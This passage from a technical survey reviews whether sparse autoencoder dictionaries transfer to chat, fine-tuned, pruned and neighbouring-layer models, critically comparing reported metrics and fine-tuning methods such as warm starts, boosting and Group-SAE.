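In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Mencattini and Florea (2024) extended the test to models fine-tuned for specific subjects. They applied public base-model dictionaries to a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code and to MetaMath, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics. They removed outliers before measuring explained variance and loss.

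| Model | Mean cosine similarity to base activations | L0 | Splice loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | – | 83 | 0.15 | 68% |
| Mistral-7B mathematics | 0.965 | 90 | 0.16 | 58% |
| Gemma v1 2B base | – | 54 | 0.51 | 97% |
| Gemma v1 2B code | 0.669 | 85 | 4.21 | −1,027% |

The Mistral dictionary transferred about as well to the mathematics model as Kissane and colleagues' dictionary had to the chat model. Splice loss barely changed, but explained variance fell by ten points. The Gemma dictionary failed completely. Forty-eight percent of its latents never activated on the base model in a sample of 256,000 tokens, but nearly all of these activated on the code model. In a sample of 100 of these newly active latents, none had an activation above 1.1, so they were probably not the main source of error.

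Mencattini and Florea also compared when individual latents activated in the two versions of each model. For latents in the normal range of activity, the average correlation was 0.96 in Mistral but only 0.39 in Gemma. About a tenth of the sampled Gemma latents still had correlations above 0.8, so some may be usable even though the dictionary as a whole is not. Mencattini and Florea caution, however, that these high correlations could be noise.

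The experiment does not show that training on code is more disruptive than training on mathematics. The code model started from Gemma's chat model, on which the base dictionary had already failed, and Mencattini and Florea did not measure that intermediate step. They also tested both models on the text used to train the dictionaries, so the good result for the mathematics model is weak evidence of how well the dictionary would work on mathematical problems.

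### Chat markers and instruction data

Chat models receive text with special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. These tokens are rare or absent in general text, so a dictionary trained on general text has little chance to learn them. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICML 2026) measured how much this matters and proposed a different way to train dictionaries for chat models.

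Their method, FAST, feeds whole instruction dialogues to the chat model one at a time, with the markers in place. The usual method joins many documents and cuts the result into blocks of equal length, so a dialogue can begin halfway through a block, after unrelated text. The model's attention layers can then mix that text into the dialogue's activations.

Li and colleagues report a log-scaled error of 0.65 for FAST against 5.20 for a baseline. The experiment did not include a base dictionary, so this result is not evidence against reusing one. They trained both baselines on the chat models themselves. One used blocks of general text from the Pile, and the other used the same dialogues as FAST, joined and cut into blocks. They trained each dictionary on about 41 million tokens.

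The headline figures are also base-2 logarithms of the error on special tokens only, for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B's chat model. On the original scale, the Pile dictionary's error was about 23 times that of FAST. The dialogue-block dictionary scored 1.51, so its error was only about 1.8 times that of FAST. Most of the improvement on special tokens therefore came from training on dialogues, whether or not they were kept separate.

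The advantage is smaller when error is measured over all tokens. At layer 20 of Llama-3.2-3B's chat model, FAST's error was 16 percent lower than the Pile dictionary's and 2 percent lower than the dialogue-block dictionary's. Keeping dialogues separate made more difference at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B's chat model with a JumpReLU dictionary, where it reduced overall error by about 35 percent, even with both methods limited to 2,048 tokens of context.

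A base dictionary trained on general text would probably reconstruct dialogue markers poorly, as the Pile baseline does, because the markers would be just as unfamiliar and the model would also have changed. Some of this error may come from outliers, since a formatted Qwen dialogue opens with a special token, where massive activations are likely. Anyone applying a base dictionary to conversations should therefore measure its error on the markers separately from its error on the words.

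### Pruned models

Pruning changes a model in a controlled way, because the researcher chooses how many weights to remove. In the Gemma 3 1B test described earlier, the official dictionary still explained nearly all the variance after Wanda removed half the weights. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* concludes from this that existing dictionaries remain usable at this level of pruning.

But the pruned model barely worked. Perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, rose from 64 to 34,020 with Wanda and to over a million with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. A dictionary can accurately reconstruct the activations of a broken model, so the low FVU does not show that the latents still describe useful computation.

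The starting FVU of 0.011 is also suspiciously low. Delisle and Tan scored eight official dictionaries for nearby layers of the same model, leaving out start tokens, and found FVUs between 0.05 and 0.17. Those dictionaries activated 20 to 61 latents per token, while the one in the pruning test activated only 11, which would normally mean a larger error. The pruning test may have included start tokens, whose massive activations would add a lot of easily explained variance. In that case, reconstruction of ordinary tokens could have worsened more than the increase from 0.011 to 0.024 indicates.

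The damage is more visible in Gemma 2 2B. With half of the weights removed, FVU rose from 0.267 to 0.373 under Wanda and to 0.533 under magnitude pruning. L0 rose from 89 to 112 under Wanda but fell to 58 under magnitude pruning, so the fit can worsen whether L0 rises or falls.

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) made the more informative comparison with a dictionary retrained on the pruned model. They also used Wanda to remove half the weights from Gemma 2 2B. At layer 12 of the residual stream, the original dictionary explained 86.7 percent of the variance and the retrained one 88.3 percent, but the original had the lower splice loss, 0.11 against 0.17. The gap in explained variance was wider for attention outputs, at 80.2 against 85.9 percent, so the original left 40 percent more variance unexplained.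 The gap was similar for MLP outputs but is harder to interpret, because the loss before splicing was 5.06 in the original dictionary's run and 3.13 in the retrained one's.

Gupte and colleagues recommend pruning the dictionary along with the model, but in their residual stream results, the unpruned dictionary did at least as well as the pruned ones. Explained variance was 86.7 percent with a quarter of the dictionary's weights removed and 82.8 percent with half removed.

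Gupte and colleagues' residual stream result implies an FVU of 0.133, about a third of the 0.373 in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* for the same model, layer, pruning method and share of weights removed. But their pruned model had a perplexity of 23 (a loss of 3.13), while the other study's had a perplexity of 904. Part of that difference may come from the evaluation, since the other study measured an implausible perplexity of 410 even before pruning. The two results are therefore hard to combine into an estimate of how much pruning a dictionary can tolerate.

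*How Pruning Reshapes Features* also reports that rare latents survive pruning better than common ones. The researchers trained new dictionaries on the pruned models and looked for a close match to each latent from the intact model. After the Wanda pruning method removed half of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 65 percent of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 0.6 percent of the most common fifth.

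The survival of rare latents may reflect how the dictionaries were trained more than the effect of pruning. Two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random weights matched on fewer than 4 percent of latents, whereas those for intact and lightly pruned models matched on 50 to 80 percent. This gap suggests that the dictionaries for the intact and pruned models started from the same random weights. A latent that rarely activates receives few updates, so it could stay near its starting point in both dictionaries and count as surviving even if it had learned little. Survival is therefore a weak reason to trust rare latents after pruning.

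### Predicting failure cheaply

The distance between two models' weights is easy to compute without running either model. It correctly singled out Gemma v1 2B, but it can mislead when comparing pruning methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so it changes the weights by the smallest possible Euclidean distance for a given number removed. It still damaged the dictionary's fit more than Wanda did in both Gemma models. Distance doesn't account for how much the model relies on the changed weights, so a small change can do more harm than a larger one.

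Comparing activations requires running both models on the same text. In Mencattini and Florea's two cases, the dictionary transferred well when the mean cosine similarity was 0.965 and failed when it was 0.669. They call this relationship anecdotal, and two cases can't establish a threshold. A low similarity doesn't necessarily mean failure, since Galichin and colleagues found that base-model dictionaries could still reconstruct chat-model activations that had moved substantially.

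Measuring activation length by token type is the best-supported check. Kissane and colleagues, Mencattini and Florea, and Delisle and Tan all found that a few very long activations can ruin a dictionary's scores, and the mechanism is well understood. The check has to be made at the layer where the dictionary will be used, because results can differ widely between layers. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the dominant direction accounted for 21 percent of the variance after layer 1, 93 percent after layer 3 and 45 percent after layer 10. Normal lengths do not guarantee a good transfer, because ordinary activations may still have changed direction.

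These measurements are most useful for choosing among many fine-tuned models before running a dictionary on any of them. For a single model, testing the dictionary directly takes little more work. Kissane and colleagues used only 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of general text to evaluate each swap. A test of that size can also measure L0 and reconstruction error separately for opening tokens, newlines, chat markers and ordinary words, which would expose most of the failures described here.

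## Fine-tuning an existing dictionary for a changed model

When a base model's dictionary scores badly on the chat model, researchers can continue training it on the chat model's activations. Kissane and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the two model pairs where the base dictionary had mostly worked on the chat model. For Mistral, they trained on 5 million more tokens and got a dictionary similar in quality to one trained from scratch on 800 million.

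### The procedure

The settings below are the ones Kissane and colleagues used for Mistral.

1. Load the old dictionary's weights and keep its latents in the same order. Latent 500 in the new dictionary then descends from latent 500 in the old one, so researchers can compare the two.
2. Scale the chat model's activations the way the original training did. For Mistral this meant an average length of 64.
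3. Raise the learning rate to its original peak over the first 5 percent of training and lower it to zero over the last 20 percent. Apply the sparsity penalty at full strength from the start. New dictionaries usually get a gradual increase, but an old one is already sparse.
4. Choose the text. Kissane and colleagues used the Pile, as in the original training, and this time they kept the outlier-norm activations.
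5. Stop early. With batches of 256, 5 million tokens give about 19,500 updates. The original training used batches of 4,096 and made about 195,000 updates, so fine-tuning took a tenth of the updates but only 1/160 of the tokens.

This was their first attempt on Mistral. They did not tune the settings and expected that others could improve on them.

### Results on Mistral and Qwen

These scores are for general text, with no tokens removed:

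| Chat model | Dictionary | L0 | Splice loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | base, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Mistral-7B | base, fine-tuned on 5 million tokens | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | chat, from scratch | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base, unchanged | 46 | 0.70 | −160.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base, fine-tuned on 2.5 million tokens | 28 | 0.39 | 74.2% |
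| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat, from scratch | 28 | 0.43 | 76.2% |

Most of the 33-point gain on Mistral comes from outlier tokens. With those tokens left out, the unchanged dictionary already explained 60.9 percent of the variance, so the gain on ordinary tokens is probably about 4.5 points, roughly half the gap between the unchanged dictionary and the one trained from scratch. The fine-tuned dictionary is sparser than the other two and might have closed more of the gap at equal L0. On Qwen, the same comparison gives a gain of 15 points on ordinary tokens, almost nine tenths of the gap, although L0 rose from 18 to 28.

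The case for fine-tuning is weaker when judged by splice loss. When the test left out the outliers, the unchanged dictionaries had splice losses of 0.10 on Mistral and 0.24 on Qwen, compared with 0.11 and 0.39 for the fine-tuned dictionaries on all tokens. A researcher who only needs low loss on general text could keep the old dictionary and leave the few outlier activations as they are.

Kissane and colleagues did not test whether the latents of the fine-tuned dictionaries are interpretable, though they noted that a dictionary with good scores but less interpretable latents would be less useful. They also did not fine-tune the dictionary for Gemma v1 2B, the pair where frozen reuse failed completely, so their results don't show whether a short fine-tune can repair such a severe failure on ordinary tokens.

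### The chat dictionaries of Gemma Scope 2

Kissane and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on the chat model's own replies as a next step, and Google DeepMind did this for Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025. For the original Gemma Scope in 2024, Lieberum and colleagues had trained the few chat dictionaries from scratch, on 4 or 8 billion tokens. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues instead fine-tuned the base dictionaries on conversations. They took user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant's OASST1 and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the corresponding Gemma 3 chat model write the replies.

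This choice of data addresses the change of text, which Galichin and colleagues had found raised the error more than the change of model did. The fine-tuning also covered the release's crosscoders and its transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

McDougall and colleagues say that starting from the base dictionaries makes training converge faster, keeps sparsity more stable, and lets researchers compare each chat dictionary directly with its base counterpart. They also cite Kissane and colleagues as having found that such transfer keeps the latents interpretable, but Kissane and colleagues explicitly left interpretability untested.

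The main text of the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper gives no token count for the fine-tuning and does not compare the fine-tuned dictionaries with unchanged ones on chat text. The paper therefore shows that the method was practical for a large project, but adds little evidence on how much fine-tuning improves a dictionary or how long to fine-tune it.

### Undoing a folded scaling constant

Anyone who wants to fine-tune a published dictionary may first have to undo a change to its weights. Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations by a constant $C$ during training, so that their mean squared length was 1. This let them use the same learning rate and sparsity penalty at every layer, even though raw activations differ greatly in size between layers. During training, the dictionary computed

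$$f = \text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}\!\left(W_{enc}\left(\frac{x}{C} - b_{dec}\right) + b_{enc}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = C\,(W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec})$$

Before release, they folded the constant into the weights so that users could apply the dictionary to raw activations:

$$\theta' = C\theta, \qquad b'_{dec} = C\,b_{dec}, \qquad b'_{enc} = C\,b_{enc} - C\,W_{enc}\,b_{dec}$$

The encoder and decoder matrices stay the same. The reconstructions do too, but the latent activations are now $C$ times as large.

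The folded version works well for analysis but is a bad starting point for training. If $C$ is 100, the squared error on raw activations is 10,000 times as large as in the original training, while the sparsity penalty is unchanged because it counts active latents. With the original coefficient, the penalty would have almost no influence and the dictionary would probably become dense. The thresholds would also train badly, because their gradient comes only from values within a narrow window around each threshold, and that window would stay the same width while the values spread out a hundredfold. Lieberum and colleagues found that thresholds can fail to train at all when the window is too narrow, so the dictionary isn't sparse enough.

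Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, had to solve this problem without knowing $C$. They had fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to distinguish AI-written text from human text, and wanted to adapt Gemma Scope dictionaries to the changed model at four layers. For each layer they calculated a new constant $K$, the root mean square length of the activations on their own data, and divided it out:

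$$\theta = \frac{\theta'}{K}, \qquad b_{dec} = \frac{b'_{dec}}{K}, \qquad b_{enc} = \frac{b'_{enc}}{K} + W_{enc}\,\frac{b'_{dec}}{K}$$

After training, they folded the constant back in.

$K$ does not have to equal the original $C$. Substituting these values into the training formula, with $K$ in place of $C$, gives exactly the released dictionary's reconstruction for any positive $K$. A poor estimate of $K$ therefore leaves the initial reconstruction unchanged, but it changes the balance between error and sparsity once training resumes. Outliers can distort the estimate. If one activation in 500 is 25 times as long as the others, $K$ will be about 50 percent too large, which shrinks the squared error on ordinary tokens and makes the sparsity penalty about 2.2 times as strong relative to that error. Calculating $K$ without the outliers is safer.

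Dugan and colleagues also provide some evidence that a fine-tuned dictionary can have plenty of interpretable latents. They fine-tuned dictionaries for the original Gemma 2 2B on text from the detection task, had a language model describe the latents, and built detectors using only latents whose descriptions predicted their activity well. On a test set with unfamiliar sources, these detectors had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.2, compared with 80.9 for detectors built from the unchanged dictionaries. But the language model described the latents after fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that old labels still apply.

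The same experiment shows why reconstruction scores from two models are hard to compare. At the deepest of the four layers, the dictionary fine-tuned for the detector model had an FVU of 5.2 percent with only 7 active latents per token, while the one fine-tuned for the original model had an FVU of 13.8 percent with 74. Yet a detector built from the detector model's dictionaries scored only 75.4 on the unfamiliar sources, almost the same as the detector model itself. The detector model's activations were easier to reconstruct, probably because training on a yes-or-no question had simplified them, and its dictionaries reproduced the model's weakness on unfamiliar sources as well as its skill.

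### Training on the model's predictions

Squared error treats every direction in an activation alike, although some matter more to the model's predictions. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a short final stage that takes predictions into account. It splices the reconstruction into the model and compares the resulting next-token probabilities $p(\hat{x})$ with the original ones $p(x)$. The difference between them is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The loss is

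$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\text{KL}}$$

with $\alpha$ recalculated for every batch and treated as a constant when computing gradients. The two terms then have equal size and the total stays on the scale of the squared error, so the old sparsity penalty still fits. McDougall and colleagues used a version of this method on a few of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries.

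On Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, 25 million tokens of this training reduced splice loss by 20 to 50 percent. Each token takes more compute than in ordinary training because the gradient has to pass through the rest of the language model. At the sparsest setting, with 20 active latents per token, training had not converged after 25 million tokens.

Karvonen also ran SAEBench, a set of tests for how useful a dictionary is. The results were mixed, so a lower splice loss doesn't guarantee more useful latents. ReLU dictionaries got better at representing a known concept with a single latent, and at changing one attribute of an entity while preserving the others, such as changing a city's location but not its language. They got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. TopK dictionaries changed less, and often in the opposite direction.

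Much smaller changes gave a large part of the improvement. One was a low-rank adapter, which keeps a weight matrix frozen and trains a small correction to it. With rank 2, the correction can move each decoder direction $d_i$ only along the same two vectors:

$$d_i' = d_i + a_i u_1 + b_i u_2$$

Such an adapter on the dictionary gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. Correcting the output of an unchanged dictionary with a small linear layer or a two-layer network gave about 60 percent of that benefit. Adding one of these corrections after full fine-tuning gained almost nothing. Karvonen concludes that a substantial part of the error has a common source that is easy to correct.

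All of these experiments used the model on which the dictionary was originally trained. In a chat model, the error that is easiest to correct may matter less than the rest. The base dictionaries for Mistral and Gemma 2 9B already came close to the chat dictionaries on splice loss and fell short mainly on explained variance. Training on predictions puts more weight on splice loss, which already transfers well. It could even make a poor fit harder to notice, because the loss would improve while the dictionary still lacked directions that have little effect on the next token.

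Another option is to adapt the language model to the dictionary. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes tests in which the dictionary stayed frozen and low-rank adapters changed the model's later layers.

After training on 15 million tokens, the adapters closed 30 to 55 percent of the loss gap on Gemma Scope dictionaries. Karvonen found that adapters placed only after the dictionary were clearly weaker than fine-tuning the dictionary itself. Adapters are also poorly suited to studying what chat training did to a model, because using them means training the model further to fit an old dictionary.

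### Adding a second dictionary

Full fine-tuning can damage what a dictionary already does well. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured this on a single model, Qwen-2.5-7B, by moving its dictionary from educational web pages to specialised text. They also proposed an alternative that leaves the old dictionary frozen and trains a small second one on its errors. The second dictionary reads the same activation $x$, but its target is the part the first one missed:

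$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

It has 1,024 latents, with about five active per token during training. Because it has no decoder bias, it adds nothing to the old reconstruction when none of its latents is active.

Each method in the comparison trained on a billion tokens per domain. These are the results for United Nations debates:

| Method | Explained variance, general text | L0, general text | Explained variance, debates | L0, debates |
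|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old dictionary, unchanged | 71.9% | 50 | 69.3% | 56 |
| Second dictionary trained on errors | 71.9% | 50 | 77.4% | 61 |
| New random latents added, old ones frozen | 71.6% | 52 | 77.4% | 64 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.5% | 81 | 85.0% | 50 |

Full fine-tuning gave by far the best dictionary for the debates but ruined it for general text, and the same happened with chemistry and Russian. The second dictionary's advantage over adding new latents was small. On chemistry and Russian, the added latents explained 1.0 and 1.6 points more variance than the second dictionary, but they used more active latents per token and fit general text slightly worse.

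The second dictionary also needs a lot of training for its size. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, it could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31 percent, because its poorly trained latents activated when they should not have. This interference nearly disappeared after about 200 million tokens, 40 times as many as Kissane and colleagues used for Mistral.

Koriagin and colleagues had a language model judge whether descriptions of the latents predicted where they were active. The new latents scored 0.75 on average and the old ones 0.67. But the new latents were tested on chemistry text and the old ones on general web pages, so the difference in scores may be partly due to the text.

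Forgetting matters less when the model has changed, because the original dictionary remains available for the original model. It still matters if the chat model will also process text unlike the fine-tuning data. Training on a mixture of conversations and general text is one precaution, but when Koriagin and colleagues tried several mixtures in their setting, the second dictionary balanced the two kinds of text better.

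Rare concepts are a further difficulty, since an average error rewards the dictionary mostly for common ones. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes fine-tuning on text from a narrow subject with a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples with the largest losses $\ell_i$:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\ell_i}\right)$$

For two examples with losses of 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 3, while the tilted loss with $t = 2$ is 4.65, close to the larger loss. Training with the tilted loss makes the latents less specialised, and they give less precise control over individual concepts. On a changed model, the largest errors may come from outlier-norm activations, so training with a tilted loss could mainly reduce those errors unless the researcher removes the outliers first.

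### What each method can change

The methods differ in which parts of the old dictionary they can alter:

| Method | Encoder | Thresholds | Decoder directions | Number of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, with or without predictions | free | free | free | fixed |
| Decoder-only fine-tuning | fixed | fixed | free | fixed |
| Linear correction after the decoder | fixed | fixed | one shared change | fixed |
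| Adapters in the language model | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Second dictionary | old part fixed | old part fixed | old part fixed | grows |

Decoder-only fine-tuning comes from work on image generators. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses it to adapt a dictionary to a new domain from a small set of prompts, optionally mixed with activations from the old domain. Each input activation still turns on the same latents, and only what they add to the reconstruction changes.

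Retraining only the decoder would not fix the outlier failure in Mistral and Qwen, where thousands of latents became active on a single token. A new decoder could make their sum less harmful, but switching them off requires changing the encoder, its biases or its thresholds. If a concept's direction is slightly different in the chat model, both the encoder and decoder need to change to match it. If a concept has no latent at all, full fine-tuning has to repurpose an existing one, while a second dictionary can add a new one.

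A frozen dictionary's labels can become wrong when the chat model uses old directions in new contexts. Fully fine-tuning the dictionary can also make labels wrong by changing the latents' own directions. With either method, researchers have to check the labels they rely on against the chat model's own text.

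## Starting a dictionary from a neighbouring layer or a related model

The tests so far reused a dictionary at the same layer of a different model. Researchers can also reuse a dictionary at another layer of the same model, or in a model of a different size, whose activations have a different number of coordinates. In tests of both, the old dictionary was more useful as a starting point for training than it was unchanged.

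### Why neighbouring layers have similar activations

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a token's vector carries over from one layer to the next. If $x_l$ is the vector after layer $l$, then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_{l+1} + m_{l+1}$$

where $a_{l+1}$ and $m_{l+1}$ are the outputs of the next layer's attention and MLP. How far the vector turns depends on the size of this update. An update at right angles to the stream and half as long turns it by about 27 degrees.

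For Group-SAE, a method of sharing dictionaries between layers, Ghilardi and colleagues measured this turning as an angular distance:

$$d(x, y) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert y \rVert}\right)$$

Angular distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. The researchers averaged it over 10 million tokens for every pair of layers in three Pythia models. Their published results imply that the closest two layers are about 0.19 (34 degrees) apart in Pythia-160M and about 0.15 (27 degrees) apart in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

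An angle of 34 degrees corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.83. The base and chat models that Galichin and colleagues compared had similarities of at least 0.9 on more than 80 percent of tokens. Moving a dictionary by one layer can therefore be a bigger change than moving it from a base model to a chat model, at least in a small model with few layers.

### Moving dictionaries between the layers of Pythia-160M

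Ghilardi and colleagues trained one JumpReLU dictionary for each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, each with 6,144 latents, on 1 billion tokens of the Pile. They then ran every dictionary on every layer without further training and measured the loss recovered.

Dictionaries reused on other layers without further training worked only partly. They did best on adjacent layers, and better on the layer before their own than on the layer after it. Ghilardi and colleagues thought the transfer might be too unreliable for practical use.

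Ghilardi and colleagues attribute the partial success to the small angles between adjacent layers. But the angle between two layers is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why dictionaries transfer better to earlier layers. Given the sum above, the reason may be that a dictionary for layer 8 has learned to reconstruct most of what is already present after layer 7, while a dictionary for layer 7 was not trained on what layer 8 adds and may have no latents for it. They did not test this explanation.

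They also used each dictionary as a warm start for its neighbours. A forward warm start takes the weights from the layer before, and a backward warm start takes them from the layer after. Training then continued on the new layer's activations for up to 500 million tokens, at a third of the original learning rate. They scored each result by how much of the gap between frozen reuse and training from scratch it closed:

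$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{S_{warm} - S_{frozen}}{S_{scratch} - S_{frozen}}$$

$S$ is the loss recovered. A value of 1 means the dictionary does as well as the one trained from scratch on 1 billion tokens, and a higher value means it does better. Each row below summarises 11 layers, numbered from 0.

| Warm start | Training tokens | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 100 million | 0.95 | 0.44 (layer 6) | 1.00 (layer 11) |
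| Forward | 500 million | 0.97 | 0.49 (layer 6) | 1.01 (layer 11) |
| Backward | 100 million | 0.94 | 0.38 (layer 5) | 1.05 (layer 3) |
| Backward | 500 million | 0.98 | 0.43 (layer 5) | 1.10 (layer 3) |

The values at layers 5 and 6 are low because the frozen dictionary from the neighbouring layer was already almost as good as the one trained from scratch, so there was hardly any gap to close.

With a tenth of the tokens, a warm start came close to training from scratch at most layers. Ghilardi and colleagues describe the results as almost equal or even superior. After 100 million tokens, one of the 11 forward dictionaries and three of the 11 backward ones were better by this measure than dictionaries trained from scratch.

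The averages across layers look more favourable to warm starts, especially backward ones, but they cover different sets of layers. The backward average leaves out layer 11, which has no later layer to start from. The forward average leaves out layer 0, which has no earlier one, and the average for training from scratch includes all 12 layers. If layer 11 is harder to reconstruct than the others, leaving it out makes backward warm starts look better than they are.

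The comparison is also with finished dictionaries, so it doesn't show how good a new dictionary would have been after the same 100 million tokens. Because training usually brings the largest improvements early on, some of the apparent advantage may come from stopping early, which would also save tokens when training from scratch.

Besides reconstruction, Ghilardi and colleagues tested the dictionaries on three simple language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. They kept only the most important latents and replaced the rest with their average values. The model did better with the warm-started dictionaries than with those trained from scratch. Human annotators also judged 32 random latents per layer for each method and found no significant difference in how many were interpretable.

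On a measure of how directly latents affect the next token, forward warm starts scored above training from scratch and backward ones scored below it, although the backward ones had reconstructed better. The measure used only 64 handwritten prompts, so it is weak evidence for choosing a direction.

Ghilardi and colleagues advise caution when warm-starting a dictionary at the last layer. For each layer, they compared the decoder directions of the warm-started dictionary with those of the dictionary trained from scratch, averaging the cosine similarity between each direction and its best match in the other dictionary. The average declined with depth and fell sharply at the last layer, even though the loss scores showed no such drop. After 500 million tokens, the forward warm start at layer 11 had closed the whole gap in loss score.

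This does not prove that the warm-started dictionary is worse, since two dictionaries trained from different random weights can also disagree on most latents. But the deepest layers were also the exception in the chat-model tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Dream-7B. Ghilardi and colleagues gave the last layer its own dictionary in Group-SAE because that layer's reconstruction errors consistently followed a different pattern.

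### Shared features or inherited latents

Ghilardi and colleagues read through the warm-started latents and found that many kept their meaning from the source layer, especially the most interpretable ones. They call this feature transfer. For example, latent 949 had similar top activations in the layer 8 dictionary and in the layer 7 and 9 dictionaries that started from it.

To measure it, they compared each latent in the old dictionary with the latent at the same index in the new one. For each latent, they listed the tokens that activated it most, the output tokens it promoted most and the output tokens it suppressed most. The score was the share of tokens that the old and new lists had in common. Backward warm starts scored lower than forward ones at nearly every layer, so their latents changed more.

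The layers may share these features because the residual stream carries them forward. If so, a latent that keeps its meaning would be correct in both layers, and researchers could reuse its label.

The other reading is that the new dictionary inherited the latents and training was not enough to change them. Ghilardi and colleagues warn that inheritance could keep the dictionary from learning features specific to the new layer. The lower learning rate and shorter training make inheritance more likely. The number of latents is also fixed, so the dictionary can add a new feature only by replacing an old latent.

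Comparing a dictionary with its own starting point can't show which of the two readings is right. A better test would be to look for the same latents in several dictionaries trained from scratch on the new layer. A latent that appears only in the warm-started dictionary would be suspect, because a feature that really exists in that layer should keep turning up in the others. Ghilardi and colleagues left this comparison out because matching latents is much more work when the dictionaries don't share index numbers.

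Both readings are probably right for some latents. An inherited latent may detect something that is still in the stream while taking a place that a new feature needs. Better scores on the three language tasks suggest that many inherited latents are useful, but those tasks depend on common grammatical and numerical features, which neighbouring layers are likely to share.

### One dictionary for a group of layers

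If neighbouring layers share many features, one dictionary may be enough for several of them. Group-SAE, which Ghilardi and colleagues presented at EMNLP 2025, uses this approach and groups the layers in four steps.

1. Collect activations for 10 million tokens at every layer except the last.
2. Compute the average angular distance between each pair of layers.
3. Start with every layer in its own group and repeatedly merge the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the distance between their two most dissimilar layers.
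4. For each possible number of groups $G$, find the largest distance $D_g$ within each group and average these:

$$\text{AMAD}(G) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g$$

The rule is to choose the smallest number of groups whose average maximum angular distance (AMAD) is below 0.2, or 36 degrees.

Ghilardi and colleagues trained one TopK dictionary for each group of layers, with 16 latents per activation coordinate and 128 active per token. They trained each dictionary on 1 billion tokens spread at random over the group's layers, so a dictionary for four layers received only about 250 million activations from each. The researchers minimised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) instead of the raw squared error because activations differ in size between layers.

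The rule gave six groups for Pythia-160M, nine for Pythia-410M and six for Pythia-1B. In Pythia-1B, for example, layers 5 to 8 share one dictionary and layers 9 and 10 share another. Sharing dictionaries roughly halves the training compute. FVU was about 0.015 higher than with a full-size dictionary for every layer, which is 9 to 16 percent more error in these models.

A comparison with other ways to spend the same compute is more useful. Ghilardi and colleagues tried two alternatives. One split the layers into groups of nearly equal size without measuring distances, and the other used a smaller dictionary for each layer. The loss columns give splice loss as a percentage of the model's original loss.

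| Method | Pythia-160M FVU | Pythia-160M loss | Pythia-410M FVU | Pythia-410M loss | Pythia-1B FVU | Pythia-1B loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups chosen by distance | 0.108 | 6.01% | 0.138 | 5.94% | 0.182 | 6.43% |
| Groups of nearly equal size | 0.114 | 5.40% | 0.145 | 6.01% | 0.189 | 6.63% |
| Smaller dictionary per layer | 0.115 | 7.37% | 0.146 | 7.10% | 0.188 | 8.10% |

Sharing a large dictionary improved splice loss by 16 to 21 percent over training many small ones, but improved FVU by only 3 to 6 percent. Both options give about the same total number of latents, so the smaller dictionaries would not take less work to label.

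Using measured distances to group the layers helped less. Groups of nearly equal size did almost as well as the clustered groups in the two larger models, and had lower splice loss in Pythia-160M. A researcher who skipped the clustering and grouped layers in twos and threes would probably get similar results.

Ghilardi and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2 because scores worsened faster above it, but they evaluated it on the same three models and did not test other model families. The average can also hide a group with a large distance, because a layer on its own counts as zero. In Pythia-160M, the six groups (five pairs and one single layer) have an AMAD of 0.179, but the five pairs alone average about 0.215, which is above the threshold. Checking the largest distance in each group would avoid this.

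Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, wrote descriptions for 64 latents from each dictionary, and a second copy of the model used them to predict where the latents were active. Dictionaries for the chosen groups scored almost the same as single-layer dictionaries, but scores got worse with fewer, more mixed groups.

The activity of the latents also supports the view that neighbouring layers share features. Most latents in a group dictionary were most active at one layer and also active, though less so, at the layers next to it, even though nothing in the training forces a latent to be active at more than one layer. The spread was wider in larger models and in early layers.

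It doesn't show that a shared feature keeps exactly the same direction. Unlike a crosscoder, a group dictionary has only one decoder direction per latent for the whole group, so it has to represent a feature that turns gradually from layer to layer with an average direction or several latents.

### Translating a dictionary between models of different sizes

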